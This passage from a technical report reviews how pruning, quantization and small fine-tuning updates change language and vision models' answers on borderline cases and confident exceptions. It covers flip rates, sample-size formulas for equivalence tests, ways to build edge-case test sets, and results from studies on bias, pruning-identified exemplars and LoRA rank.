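- Every kind of alteration should lie within 5.5 percent of the shared curve. This failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43 percent, though it was a strict test that most of the original data would also have failed.
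- A formula based on how unevenly the divergence was spread should predict the conversion factor to within 15 percent. It missed for five models.
- The ratio of total variation to the square root of KL, taken token by token, should stay in its earlier range. It left that range for four models.

A further test on three new models also showed a weakness in total variation. On code, the median number of flips per unit fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the minimum of 0.99 that Felicio had set. On the evidence so far, total variation is the safer measure to compare across reports, but it can be off by about a tenth on unfamiliar kinds of text.

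Neither KL divergence nor flip rate shows whether an edit made a model worse. In one comparison on maths problems, two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Felicio did not test adapters or other fine-tuning, where the near-equality of flips and total variation may not hold because it depends on edits acting like random noise on the scores. A trained update that made a model more confident in every answer would raise total variation without flipping any answers.

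One of Felicio's results does hold for any edit. If the most probable answer changes, the total variation for that case must be at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities before the edit. The toy penguin's top two answers had probabilities of 93 and 7 percent, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.43. If the average total variation over all cases is 0.01, then answers this confident can have flipped in at most 2.3 percent of all cases. But penguins might be only 1 percent of the cases, so every one of them could have flipped.

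### How many edge cases a test needs

Checking the edge cases directly takes a large enough sample of them. Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equivalent, since a small test can miss even a large difference. Singh recommends a paired equivalence test instead. The developer decides in advance what difference in accuracy, m, is small enough to ignore. Both models answer the same items, and the developer claims equivalence only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The number of items needed is

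n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

where p is the churn between the two models. Each item counts as −1 if the edit spoiled the answer, +1 if it repaired it and 0 otherwise. When losses and gains balance, the variance of these values is simply p. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence to 5 percent, and the 0.842 is meant to give truly equivalent models an 80 percent chance of passing.

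The number of test items required depends on how often answers change, not on how hard the questions are. Using typical rates of change from a survey of 1,707 published comparisons, Singh calculates that testing to a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,164 items on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but only 749 on the harder GPQA.

Edge cases probably have high churn, because many of them are near-ties. If a quarter of them change between right and wrong, p is 0.25. With a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives a required sample of (2.487 × 0.5 / 0.02)², or about 3,865 edge cases. If edge cases make up 2 percent of a benchmark, a developer needs to draw about 193,000 items at random to get that many.

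Even that is too few to give an equivalent model the intended 80 percent chance of passing. The model can fail by landing too far from zero on either side, and the formula allows for only one. It passes only if its observed difference is within 0.842 standard errors of zero, which happens about 60 percent of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80 percent chance and raises the requirement to about 5,353 edge cases, or 268,000 random items. If the edit really causes a 1-point loss, m in the original formula becomes the remaining 1 point, and the developer needs about 15,500 edge cases to show that the loss is under 2 points.

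An ordinary benchmark falls far short of this. Across all the surveyed benchmarks, Singh's typical requirement for measuring overall accuracy is 1,855 items. If 2 percent of those were edge cases, there would be about 37, and the 90 percent interval for the difference on them would extend about 13.5 points on each side. Developers therefore have to collect edge cases on purpose.

Testing confident exceptions takes fewer items if the base model already gets them right, because the edit can then only cause losses. If the edited model still gets all 149 randomly chosen exceptions of this kind right, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the loss rate is below 2 percent, since 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. If it gets even one of the 149 wrong, the developer can no longer be 95 percent confident of this.

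### Ways to build an edge set

The easiest way to find borderline cases is to rank a large pool of questions by the base model's margin and keep those with the smallest. This follows from the definition of a borderline case and needs human judgement only to supply the right answers if the developer wants to measure churn. But it will miss atypical cases that the model answers confidently, such as whether a penguin is a bird.

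Khan and T found almost no benefit from running a second, more heavily compressed copy of a model to detect doubtful answers. They tested how well different signals picked out the questions that the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B got wrong, scoring each signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. The spread of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities scored 0.682, and the best measure of disagreement with a lower-precision copy scored 0.684. Showing the 8-bit copy the answer options in a shifted order and comparing its two sets of probabilities scored 0.732. These figures concern wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, which are not quite the same as near-ties, but they suggest that the base model alone is enough to find doubtful cases.

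Confident exceptions have to come from knowledge of the world, and people label them more reliably than borderline cases like the olive. The exceptions Allaway and colleagues generated could be used as test cases, provided that people check them. For moral rules, MoralExceptQA tests whether language models recognize when familiar rules allow exceptions. Human labels don't depend on any model's weaknesses, but a developer still has to run the base model to find out which exceptions it got right before the edit.

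Small groups of nearly identical questions test whether a model places a concept's boundary correctly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to existing test items, usually ones that changed the right answer. One original item is a true caption about two chow dogs of similar colour facing each other in a picture. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false. Contrast consistency measures how often a model gets every item in a contrast set right.

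Consistency across pairs is a stricter measure than accuracy. A model that answers "flies" to everything gets half of all robin-and-penguin questions right, but it is consistent on none of the pairs. A fall in consistency after an edit shows that the model has stopped making a distinction, even if its accuracy on typical birds has improved. A statement and its negation also form such a pair, which is useful for testing edits to single facts.

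Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets. One person could write around 1,000 items in about a week, though the effort varied a lot. Models scored up to 25 percent lower on these sets than on the original tests. A contrast set can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place, but it can't prove that the boundary is correct, because no one can write out every similar case. The items also aren't always borderline for the model, which may be confidently right or wrong on both sides of the boundary.

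Exceptions can also go wrong in two opposite ways. An edited model may forget that penguins don't fly, or it may start denying that ordinary birds do. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, separate the two errors with three kinds of question about one exception. Their example is a solicitor, who normally follows the client's instructions but may act without them in some circumstances:

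- In the clear case, the client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and the right step is uncontroversial. The exception applies.
- In the case with too little evidence, the client has missed two calls, but there is no deadline and the solicitor hasn't tried other ways to reach them. The exception does not apply.
- In the ambiguous case, the solicitor has been unable to reach the client for two days and a deadline is close. The client's last instruction, a week old, conflicts with what now seems best.

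Across 12 unedited models, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that 3.5 percent of the relevant answers missed an exception that applied and 1.3 percent invented one that didn't. The two rates have to be reported separately because an edit that swapped them would leave the average error unchanged, even though the model would make exceptions to the rule more often.

The design is more useful for testing edits than the existing question set, which has only 24 exception scenarios. Each scenario therefore accounts for about 4 percentage points, twice the tolerance in the sample-size example. Asking each question ten times, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did, reduces the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add new exceptions. Other language models scored the answers and agreed with one another only moderately, and no professionals checked the scenarios. The comparison between exceptions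 and ordinary rules reversed when the researchers left out one of the ten scenario templates.

A good edge set would combine these sources, using low-margin questions for borderline cases and human-labelled exceptions for cases the model answers confidently. Contrast pairs and questions with too little evidence can then test whether the edited model still applies each exception only where it should.

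### Why the edit must not choose its own test

If edge cases are defined as the questions on which the base and edited models disagree, the edited model fails on all of them, however small the edit was. Hooker and colleagues used disagreement between pruned and unpruned networks to find what they called pruning identified exemplars. This is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of picture pruning affects, but the rate of disagreement on those pictures can't show how much damage pruning does.

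Circular selection also distorts comparisons between edits. In the earlier example, an edit that shifted margins at random flipped half of the near-ties. Suppose two edits each do this independently. If a researcher builds the test from the cases the first edit flipped, the first edit changes every answer on the test and the second changes only half. The second edit then looks twice as safe, although the two are equally rough.

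The kind of case selected also depends on how badly the model is damaged. Khan and T found that 3-bit copies, which were close to guessing, disagreed most with the 8-bit copy on questions where the 8-bit copy was confident. The 8-bit copy tended to get those questions right, so a researcher who picked "edge cases" by disagreement would have collected many easy questions.

Gardner and colleagues avoid this circularity by writing contrast sets without looking at any model's answers, except perhaps on a handful of early examples. Selecting cases by low margin has to use the base model's scores, because they determine which cases are borderline, but the researcher can still choose the cases before looking at the edited model. Choosing cases with one edited copy and testing them on an independent one also avoids the circularity, but the set will still over-represent the cases that kind of edit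 tends to damage.

When questions are near-ties, keeping only those that the base model got right is a less obvious form of the same mistake. In Singh's maths example, the AWQ copy got wrong 91 of the 743 problems that the GPTQ copy got right, or 12 percent. The GPTQ copy got wrong 85 of the 737 that the AWQ copy got right, also about 12 percent. Either copy can therefore look like a damaged version of the other, depending on which is used as the baseline. For borderline cases, developers should also keep the questions that the base model got wrong, so that the gains count too.

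## Experiments that compress a whole model

### Images that pruning reclassifies

Hooker and colleagues classified every test image with 30 unpruned networks and with 30 networks all pruned to the same level. They called an image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common label differed between the two groups. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so an image can be a PIE even if both groups' most common labels are wrong.

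Networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some images even without pruning. Taking the most common label among 30 networks removes much of this noise. But if the unpruned networks split 16 to 14 on an image, the most common label can still differ after pruning just by chance.

The table shows the results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 test images. The last column counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy.

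| Edit | Overall accuracy | PIEs | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, dynamic range | 76.10% | 2,193 | 144 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, fixed point | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

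Rounding the weights from 32 to 16 bits barely changes them, yet it produced more PIEs than pruning 30 percent of them. The rounding is unlikely to have damaged the models' handling of 2,000 images. More probably, the vote on about 2,000 images was so close that almost any difference between the two groups of models could change the result. Chance also affects the count of significantly changed classes, since about 50 of 1,000 would pass a 5 percent significance test with no real effect. By both measures, this experiment detected little effect from pruning 30 percent of the weights.

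PIEs were already difficult before pruning. Unpruned networks classified about 77 percent of all test images correctly, but only 26 percent of the PIEs found at 30 percent pruning. They classified 40 percent of the PIEs found at 90 percent pruning correctly, so heavier pruning also affected easier images. On another task, classifying celebrities as blond or not, accuracy on PIEs was about 50 percent, as it would be if the networks scored the two answers almost equally.

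Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. The volunteers found that 44 percent of PIEs required a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of other images. PIEs more often showed several objects (59 percent versus 40) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20 percent versus 9). Blur and similar flaws were about equally common in both groups. Hooker and colleagues describe PIEs as harder for people as well as for networks, but they base this on the volunteers' descriptions and do not report how accurately the volunteers classified the images.

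Many PIEs are borderline cases in this report's sense. For example, a photograph of a paddle lying in a canoe fits both labels. The paper also concludes that pruning harms performance on rare cases, but it doesn't break PIEs down by how rare they are. The nearest evidence is that drawings, sculptures and other abstract depictions made up 5.8 percent of PIEs and 3.4 percent of other images.

Later research on vision models supports the general finding but points to more than one cause. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports that Tran and colleagues traced unequal harm to differences between groups in the size of the training gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. It also reports that Iofinova and colleagues linked bias at extreme sparsity to greater uncertainty in the model's outputs.

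### Flips in quantized language models

According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Dutta and colleagues brought flip counting to compressed language models in 2024. Small models can change many of their answers when compressed. Khan and T found that a 6-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B scored 49.8 percent, slightly more than the 8-bit copy's 49.5, but gave a different answer to 15.8 percent of the questions. At 4 bits with the same grouping of weights, about half the answers differed and accuracy fell to 36.8 percent.

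Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They compared ten chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights with five quantized copies of each, using about 86,000 questions from 13 datasets on social bias. The questions they used from one dataset, BBQ, give too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that it can't be determined.

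On two multiple-choice tests, BBQ and the word-association test IAT, 13 to 14 percent of individual answers flipped without a significant change in the average bias score. The study's highest figure, 21 percent, comes from free-text conversations in which another language model judged whether each reply was biased. A graduate student checked this judge by hand on three other datasets and found that only 64 percent of the changes it reported were real. The multiple-choice figures are more reliable because they don't depend on a judge.

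Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. They measured uncertainty with normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when the options share it equally. Answers with an entropy above 0.66 changed 10 to 20 percent of the time, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2 percent of the time on most datasets.

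These results fit the argument that near-ties flip first, but entropy doesn't measure the same thing as the margin. If a model is evenly split between two of three options and gives the third zero probability, its margin is zero but its normalized entropy is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, just below the threshold for high uncertainty. BBQ answers clustered around this value because the models gave almost no probability to "can't be determined". Sorting the answers by margin could therefore give a different ratio.

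Hua and colleagues tested whether uncertainty causes answers to flip by training models to be less certain before quantizing them. More answers flipped, but the researchers caution that the training may also have changed other properties of the models.

The strength of the quantization mattered more than the size of the model. Four-bit methods significantly changed 9 to 13 percent of the average bias scores, compared with about 2 percent for 8-bit rounding. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Quantization also affected groups differently. Across the quantized copies of the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, the share of biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men.

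### Pruning that breaks settled answers

To test pruning on questions that a model already handled well, Rath and Maliakkal gave three chat models 12,148 BBQ questions, five times each, and selected those on which the unpruned model never chose the stereotyped answer. These questions are closer to confident exceptions than to near-ties. Each seems to ask for one of two people, but the model should name neither.

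They then pruned the models with several methods. One of these, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. The table shows how many of the selected questions got at least one stereotyped answer in five runs after Wanda pruning.

| Model | Questions selected | 10% pruned | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
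|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 11,564 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,632 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10,393 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

A weak tendency present from the start can go undetected in five runs, but the low rates at 10 percent pruning suggest that chance accounts for little of the later increase.

At 70 percent pruning, the losses reflect general damage that goes far beyond exceptions. Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.9 to 67.7. The model chose the stereotyped answer 33.2 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from random guessing among three options.

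The result for Mistral at 50 percent pruning is more worrying for a developer, because its perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent while its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2 to 51.9 percent, well above guessing. Losing an override would produce this pattern, but the pattern appeared in only one of the three models, and the experiment didn't identify which weights held the override.

An average can hide losses on individual questions. At 50 percent pruning, Phi's overall share of stereotyped answers fell from 14.9 to 14.4 percent, but the model gave stereotyped answers to about 800 questions it had never answered that way before.

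Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruning is a greater risk than quantization. They compare the 47 to 59 percent of questions affected at 70 percent pruning with the 21 percent flip rate in quantized models.

The two figures can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. The first is the share of previously unbiased questions that got at least one stereotyped answer in five runs. The second counts changes in both directions across all the questions in one dataset, with one answer per question.

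### Borderline cases, rare cases or both

Rare cases are often borderline too, so an experiment that records only one of these properties can't show which causes the losses. PIEs mix the two, and the bias studies don't record how unfamiliar each question was. To separate them, an experiment needs unfamiliar items that the model answers with high confidence, as well as items that it answers with low confidence.

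*Sirius-Tiamat* has the most useful design for this question. It tests Laya, a 421-million-weight model that reads a text and a question and chooses from a list of named options. One group of test items uses tasks from the model's fine-tuning, such as routing support tickets, a second has answer options new to the model, and a third comes from public exam-style benchmarks. The table shows how many decisions changed in each group and how many items had a margin below 1 before compression.

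| Items | Number | Margin below 1 | Changed by 4-bit rounding | Changed by deleting 6 layers | Changed by deleting 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 1,221 | 4% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| New answer options | 273 | 7% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Public benchmarks | 800 | 59% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 24.2% |

Low margins could explain most of the flips from deleting layers. If every benchmark question that flipped had a margin below 1, then deleting six layers flipped 9.1/59, or about 15 percent, of these low-margin questions. At the same rate, 0.6 percent of the familiar items and 1.1 percent of the items with new options would flip, close to the actual 0.9 and 0 percent.

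The same calculation predicts too few changes for rounding. If 4-bit rounding flipped only low-margin benchmark questions, it flipped 36 percent of them, which predicts changes of 1.5 percent on familiar tasks and 2.5 percent on new options. The actual rates were about three times as high on familiar tasks and four times as high on new options. Rounding therefore seems to have also changed some answers with higher margins, especially when the options were new. This is only a hint that unfamiliarity adds its own risk, because the second group had just 29 flips and margins below 1 may not be equally close to zero in each group. Language models also wrote and labelled the items in the first two groups.

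Confidence still strongly predicted which decisions changed. Averaged over six kinds of compression, 23.4 percent of decisions flipped in the least confident fifth of items, compared with 2.6 percent in the most confident fifth. For 4-bit rounding, when an item that flipped was paired at random with one that didn't, the flipped item had the smaller original margin 91 percent of the time.

Of the 171 benchmark decisions that 4-bit rounding flipped, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of four correct answers. The flips in the most confident fifth could still include lost exceptions, but the test items have no labels that would identify them.

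Retraining a compressed model restored its original decisions more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. Deleting 12 of Laya's 28 layers changed 44 percent of decisions on familiar tasks and 62 percent on unfamiliar benchmarks. Briefly training the compressed model to imitate the original reduced these figures to 9 and 45 percent. A developer who tested the retrained model only on familiar tasks would greatly overestimate how much of the original behaviour had been restored.

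### Damage and repair inside the network

A compressed model can change internally even if it predicts text as well as before. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, studied this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into "features". Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as a topic. Duan ran the original and compressed models on the same text, applied the same autoencoder to both, and measured how strongly each feature's activity in one model correlated with its activity in the other. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

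In Gemma-2-2B, 99 percent of features survived rounding to 8 bits, 81 percent survived at 7 bits and 51 percent at 6. Perplexity worsened by 2.6 percent at 8 bits but improved by 5.6 percent at 7 bits, even though nearly a fifth of the features had degraded. Small changes in perplexity are therefore a poor guide to how much rounding has altered a model.

Duan also pruned the models until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit copies. For Gemma, this meant removing 16 percent of the weights, and 39 percent of features survived, compared with 51 percent under rounding. The match was approximate, with perplexity rising 6.1 percent under pruning and 4.0 percent under rounding. In Gemma and a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, 79 to 86 percent of the features that failed under at least one method failed under both.

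The features that failed were mainly weak. At 6 bits, 5 percent of Gemma's features in the quarter with the lowest peak activity survived, compared with 92 percent in the quarter with the highest. Rarer features were not more fragile once Duan accounted for their strength. Duan also reports that Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survived pruning better than common ones.

This is evidence against the idea that compression always removes rare things first, but it may not cover exceptions. Duan counted only features active on more than one token in 1,000, and a feature for flightless birds would probably be much rarer. Degrading a feature also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, partly because other parts of the network can compensate.

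Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation on a simple task. The model reads the start of a sentence in which Mary and John are introduced and John then gives someone a drink, and it has to continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, raise the logit for the right name. The researchers disabled enough of these heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support, then measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

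In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the rest of the network compensated for the whole loss. In one with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained missing. Much of the difference between the two models came from attention heads that normally lower the leading name's logit. When the support for "Mary" weakened, these heads lowered its logit by less, which offset part of the loss. They had been subtracting about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so they could offset more of the loss in the smaller model.

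Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of internal damage, but rounding to a given number of bits may damage the relevant heads less in a large model. Their result therefore doesn't show that the same compression method always harms larger models more. This difference could help explain why Hua and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. The name task is also a typical case with a comfortable margin, so the result doesn't show whether networks repair damage to exceptions equally well.

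### How much mild compression can spare

Some models tolerate substantial compression. When Wanda pruning removed half of Gemma's weights, the model's overall share of stereotyped answers stayed at 6.5 percent, and its answers changed on only 1.3 percent of the questions it had previously answered without bias. On CIFAR-10, an image task with ten classes, Hooker and colleagues found one class significantly affected at 50 percent pruning and none at 70 percent. They suggest that the network had capacity to spare on such a small task.

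Compression can improve some behaviour. At 50 percent Wanda pruning, Phi's share of stereotyped answers about age fell from 30.1 to 22.4 percent, but its share for gender identity rose from 14.8 to 17.3 percent. Hua and colleagues note that Gonçalves and Strubell found less bias after quantizing older language models. In Hua and colleagues' study, significant changes in bias were about as likely to be increases as decreases, so an improvement on one test is weak evidence that compression has a general benefit.

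The results for distorted images are less encouraging. Hooker and colleagues tested pruned networks on photographs with added blur, fog, noise and other flaws. Pruning 70 percent of the weights lowered accuracy for every type of flaw they list, by 2 to 10 percent relative to the unpruned networks. At 90 percent pruning, the relative loss was about 8 percent for changes in brightness but reached 40 percent for one kind of noise.

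### Pruning and quantization at equal size

Eight-bit weights take up a quarter of the space of 32-bit weights. To save as much space, pruning has to remove at least 75 percent of the weights, and somewhat more if the file also records the positions of the remaining ones. The nearest level in the ImageNet experiment is 70 percent, which produced 3,073 PIEs, compared with at most 2,193 for 8-bit rounding. If about 2,000 PIEs in each count are noise, pruning added roughly 1,000 and rounding fewer than 200. Pruning also affected 372 classes, compared with at most 144 for rounding.

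Pruning weights to zero saves space only if the file format stores the zeros compactly. Rath and Maliakkal found that their pruned models took up as much storage as the originals and ran no faster on Apple hardware. In that setting, pruning risked changing the models' edge-case behaviour without providing either benefit.

*Sirius-Tiamat* compares rounding with layer deletion on Laya. With stored size limited to 600 MiB, the best rounding method changed 1.5 percent of decisions and the best deletion method changed 11.9 percent. Removing six layers changed 3.7 percent of decisions in Laya but 21.4 percent in a second model.

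The details of rounding matter as much as the number of bits. 4-bit rounding changed 76 percent of Laya's decisions on the familiar tasks and new options when each weight matrix had a single scale, but only 5.5 percent when each group of 32 weights had its own. Even an 8-bit method changed 30 percent when it also rounded the numbers passing through the network. Keeping one type of matrix at full precision reduced that to 2.9 percent.

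## Experiments that teach behaviour with a small update

Training can greatly raise a model's average score with a tiny update, but it is less clear whether such an update can also teach the edge cases of a new behaviour. Few experiments label borderline cases or exceptions, so the best evidence comes from tests of unfamiliar combinations, branching procedures or arbitrary facts.

### Thirteen trained numbers

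Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76 to 91 percent by training only 13 numbers. Ordinary LoRA can't go nearly that low. Even at rank one it has to train about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights, because it needs one for every row and column of each adapted matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, works as follows:

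1. Take the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix and keep its two strongest components.
2. Let the update only remix these two components, which takes a 2 by 2 matrix and limits ΔW to rank two.
3. Build the 2 by 2 matrix as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and train only the weights in that sum.
4. Share the same trained numbers among many of the model's matrices.

At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. As with ordinary LoRA, this doesn't limit the norm of the update.

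The result depended on the kind of training. Morris and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95 percent and supervised fine-tuning reached 84. Morris and colleagues propose that a written answer contains many wording details that a tiny update cannot store, whereas a right-or-wrong reward on four sampled answers supplies at most four bits, all relevant to the task.

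On harder material, the benefit of a very small update varies widely between tests. Training all the weights raised the model's average score across six maths tests from 40.3 to 55.2 percent. An update of 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that gain, and one of 196 numbers achieved 87 percent. But on one of the six tests, Minerva, the 13-number update raised the score only from 25.7 to 27.1 percent, which is 11 percent of the gain from full training. Full training reached 38.6 percent on that test, and the 196-number update reached 37.1 percent.

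Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge it seemed to learn, and that training only changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Their results give some support to this. In the set-up they used for the harder tests, the model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before this training, 12 points more than in the first set-up, and training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points. They also mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

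If the update mostly activates an existing ability, the edge cases come with it. For example, a model that has already learned which birds can't fly needs only a small update to use that information. The 13-number result is therefore weak evidence about whether a tiny update can teach exceptions that the base model hasn't learned, and maths problems with one correct answer don't test for such exceptions.

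### A rule that failed on new combinations

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, tested two tasks that the base model could hardly do. In one, the model reads the map coordinates of an observer and a landmark, along with the direction the observer is facing, and must say whether the landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In the other, StepGame, it reads a chain of statements about who stands where and must work out one person's position relative to another.

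The starting model was a copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B with a small published patch that stops it from getting stuck in repetition. It got 22 percent of the observer questions and 34 percent of the StepGame questions right. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, trained on worked solutions to both tasks, got all 128 observer questions right in each of three runs and 196 to 199 of the 200 StepGame questions. The adapter has 0.09 percent as many parameters as the model. A rank-16 adapter did slightly worse on StepGame, averaging 189 correct answers.

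The form of the training examples mattered much more than the rank. When Yang and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter only on the final answers, without the worked solutions, the adapter averaged 30 correct answers out of 128 and 24 out of 200. The first score is slightly below what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

Yang and colleagues trained further rank-16 adapters with some kinds of example left out, to see how far the learned procedure extended. The table shows what share of the questions of the missing kind each model got right.

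| Missing from training | Patched model | Adapter without these examples | Adapter trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sentence patterns | 31% | 82% | 95% |
| StepGame levels 6 to 10 | 22% | 42% | 93% |
| Four combinations of heading and answer | 24% | 33% and 50% (two adapters) | 100% |

The last row comes closest to testing exceptions. The training data left out four of the 16 combinations of four headings and four answers, but included every heading and every answer in other combinations. For example, a landmark to the south is on the right of an observer facing east. An adapter correctly wrote that right is south, but then concluded that south is behind, which is true for an observer facing north. It had used a familiar pairing where the general procedure gave a different answer. Neither adapter did significantly better than the patched model on these 32 questions.

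A higher rank might not have helped, because rank 16 was enough for a perfect score when the training data included the missing combinations. Without them, the adapters learned a narrower rule that fitted the examples. A developer who teaches a rule with a small update should therefore include its unusual combinations in the training data.

### Procedures with many branches

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA fell short at every rank they tried, up to 128. They drew up flowcharts for booking a trip, solving problems with Zoom, and handling an insurance claim. The first two have 14 steps each, and the insurance flowchart has 55 steps and 2,381 possible routes that never repeat a step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations that followed routes through the flowcharts, and the researchers trained smaller models on these conversations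 without showing them the flowcharts.

They then tested each trained model in 200 conversations with a simulated user. Claude and GPT-4.1 separately scored, from 1 to 5, how well the trained model carried out the procedure.

| Procedure | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
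| Zoom | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

On the travel task, 95.5 to 99 percent of the adapters' conversations reached some end point, but Dennis and colleagues conclude that the adapters often took a wrong route there, skipping decisions or failing to collect information. If so, a developer who checked only whether conversations finished would miss most of the problem.

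Another of their scores, "graceful handling", covers changes of plan, ambiguity and edge cases. LoRA seemed to have particular trouble with these when Claude judged the Zoom results. The rank-128 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 1.31 points on graceful handling, compared with 0.36 on carrying out the procedure. But when GPT-4.1 was the judge, the adapter trailed by 0.13 points on both. Claude also wrote the training conversations and played the user, so its scores may partly reflect how closely a model imitated Claude.

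The size of LoRA's disadvantage is also uncertain because Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA and may have tested overfitted adapters. For full fine-tuning, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out conversations. For the travel adapters, they report training for 20 passes through the data but not which checkpoint they tested, and the rank-32 adapter's held-out loss was already rising after the third pass. If they tested the adapters at the end of training, overfitting could account for part of the gap and for the lower scores at rank 128.

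They argue that better training could not have closed the gap, because the required update has too high a rank. For each matrix, they measured what share of the full fine-tuning update's squared size lay in its 128 strongest directions. The average was 42.5 percent for travel, 50.8 percent for Zoom and 43.0 percent for insurance. By the Eckart-Young theorem, no rank-128 update can capture a larger share of these particular updates.

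A different rank-128 update might still teach the model to follow the procedure just as well. Full fine-tuning isn't designed to find the lowest-rank update, and much of what it changes may be irrelevant to the task. Dennis and colleagues also didn't measure full fine-tuning on a task where LoRA succeeds, so their figures can't show that procedures need an unusually high rank.

### Rank compared with noise

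Other kinds of training also spread their changes over many directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned a small model to follow instructions and found that 97 percent of the update's singular values were at least 1 percent of the largest. The difference between two random sets of starting weights gave 99.6 percent by the same measure, so a high count does not show that the change was complex.

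A second measure, the stable rank, gives a very different result. It divides the squared size of the update by the square of its largest singular value. An update with singular values of 10 and 1 has an ordinary rank of two but a stable rank of only 1.01. By this measure Altaf's update was 4.5 times as concentrated as noise, and its strongest direction accounted for 4.2 percent of the squared size, compared with 0.6 percent for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

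The 42.5 percent figure needs the same comparison. It is an average over seven types of matrix, two of which have only 256 directions, so 128 is half of them. In the other five, the strongest 128 directions held 27 to 33 percent of the update. The share was 33 percent for the query matrices in the attention layers, which are 2,048 by 2,048. Standard random matrix theory gives 21 percent for a random matrix of that shape. The update was therefore more concentrated than noise, though most of it still lay outside the strongest 128 directions.

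Altaf found much the same pattern after training on instructions, Wikipedia articles and program code, so a widely spread update does not specifically indicate procedural knowledge. Training on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated update, which suggests that concentration is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

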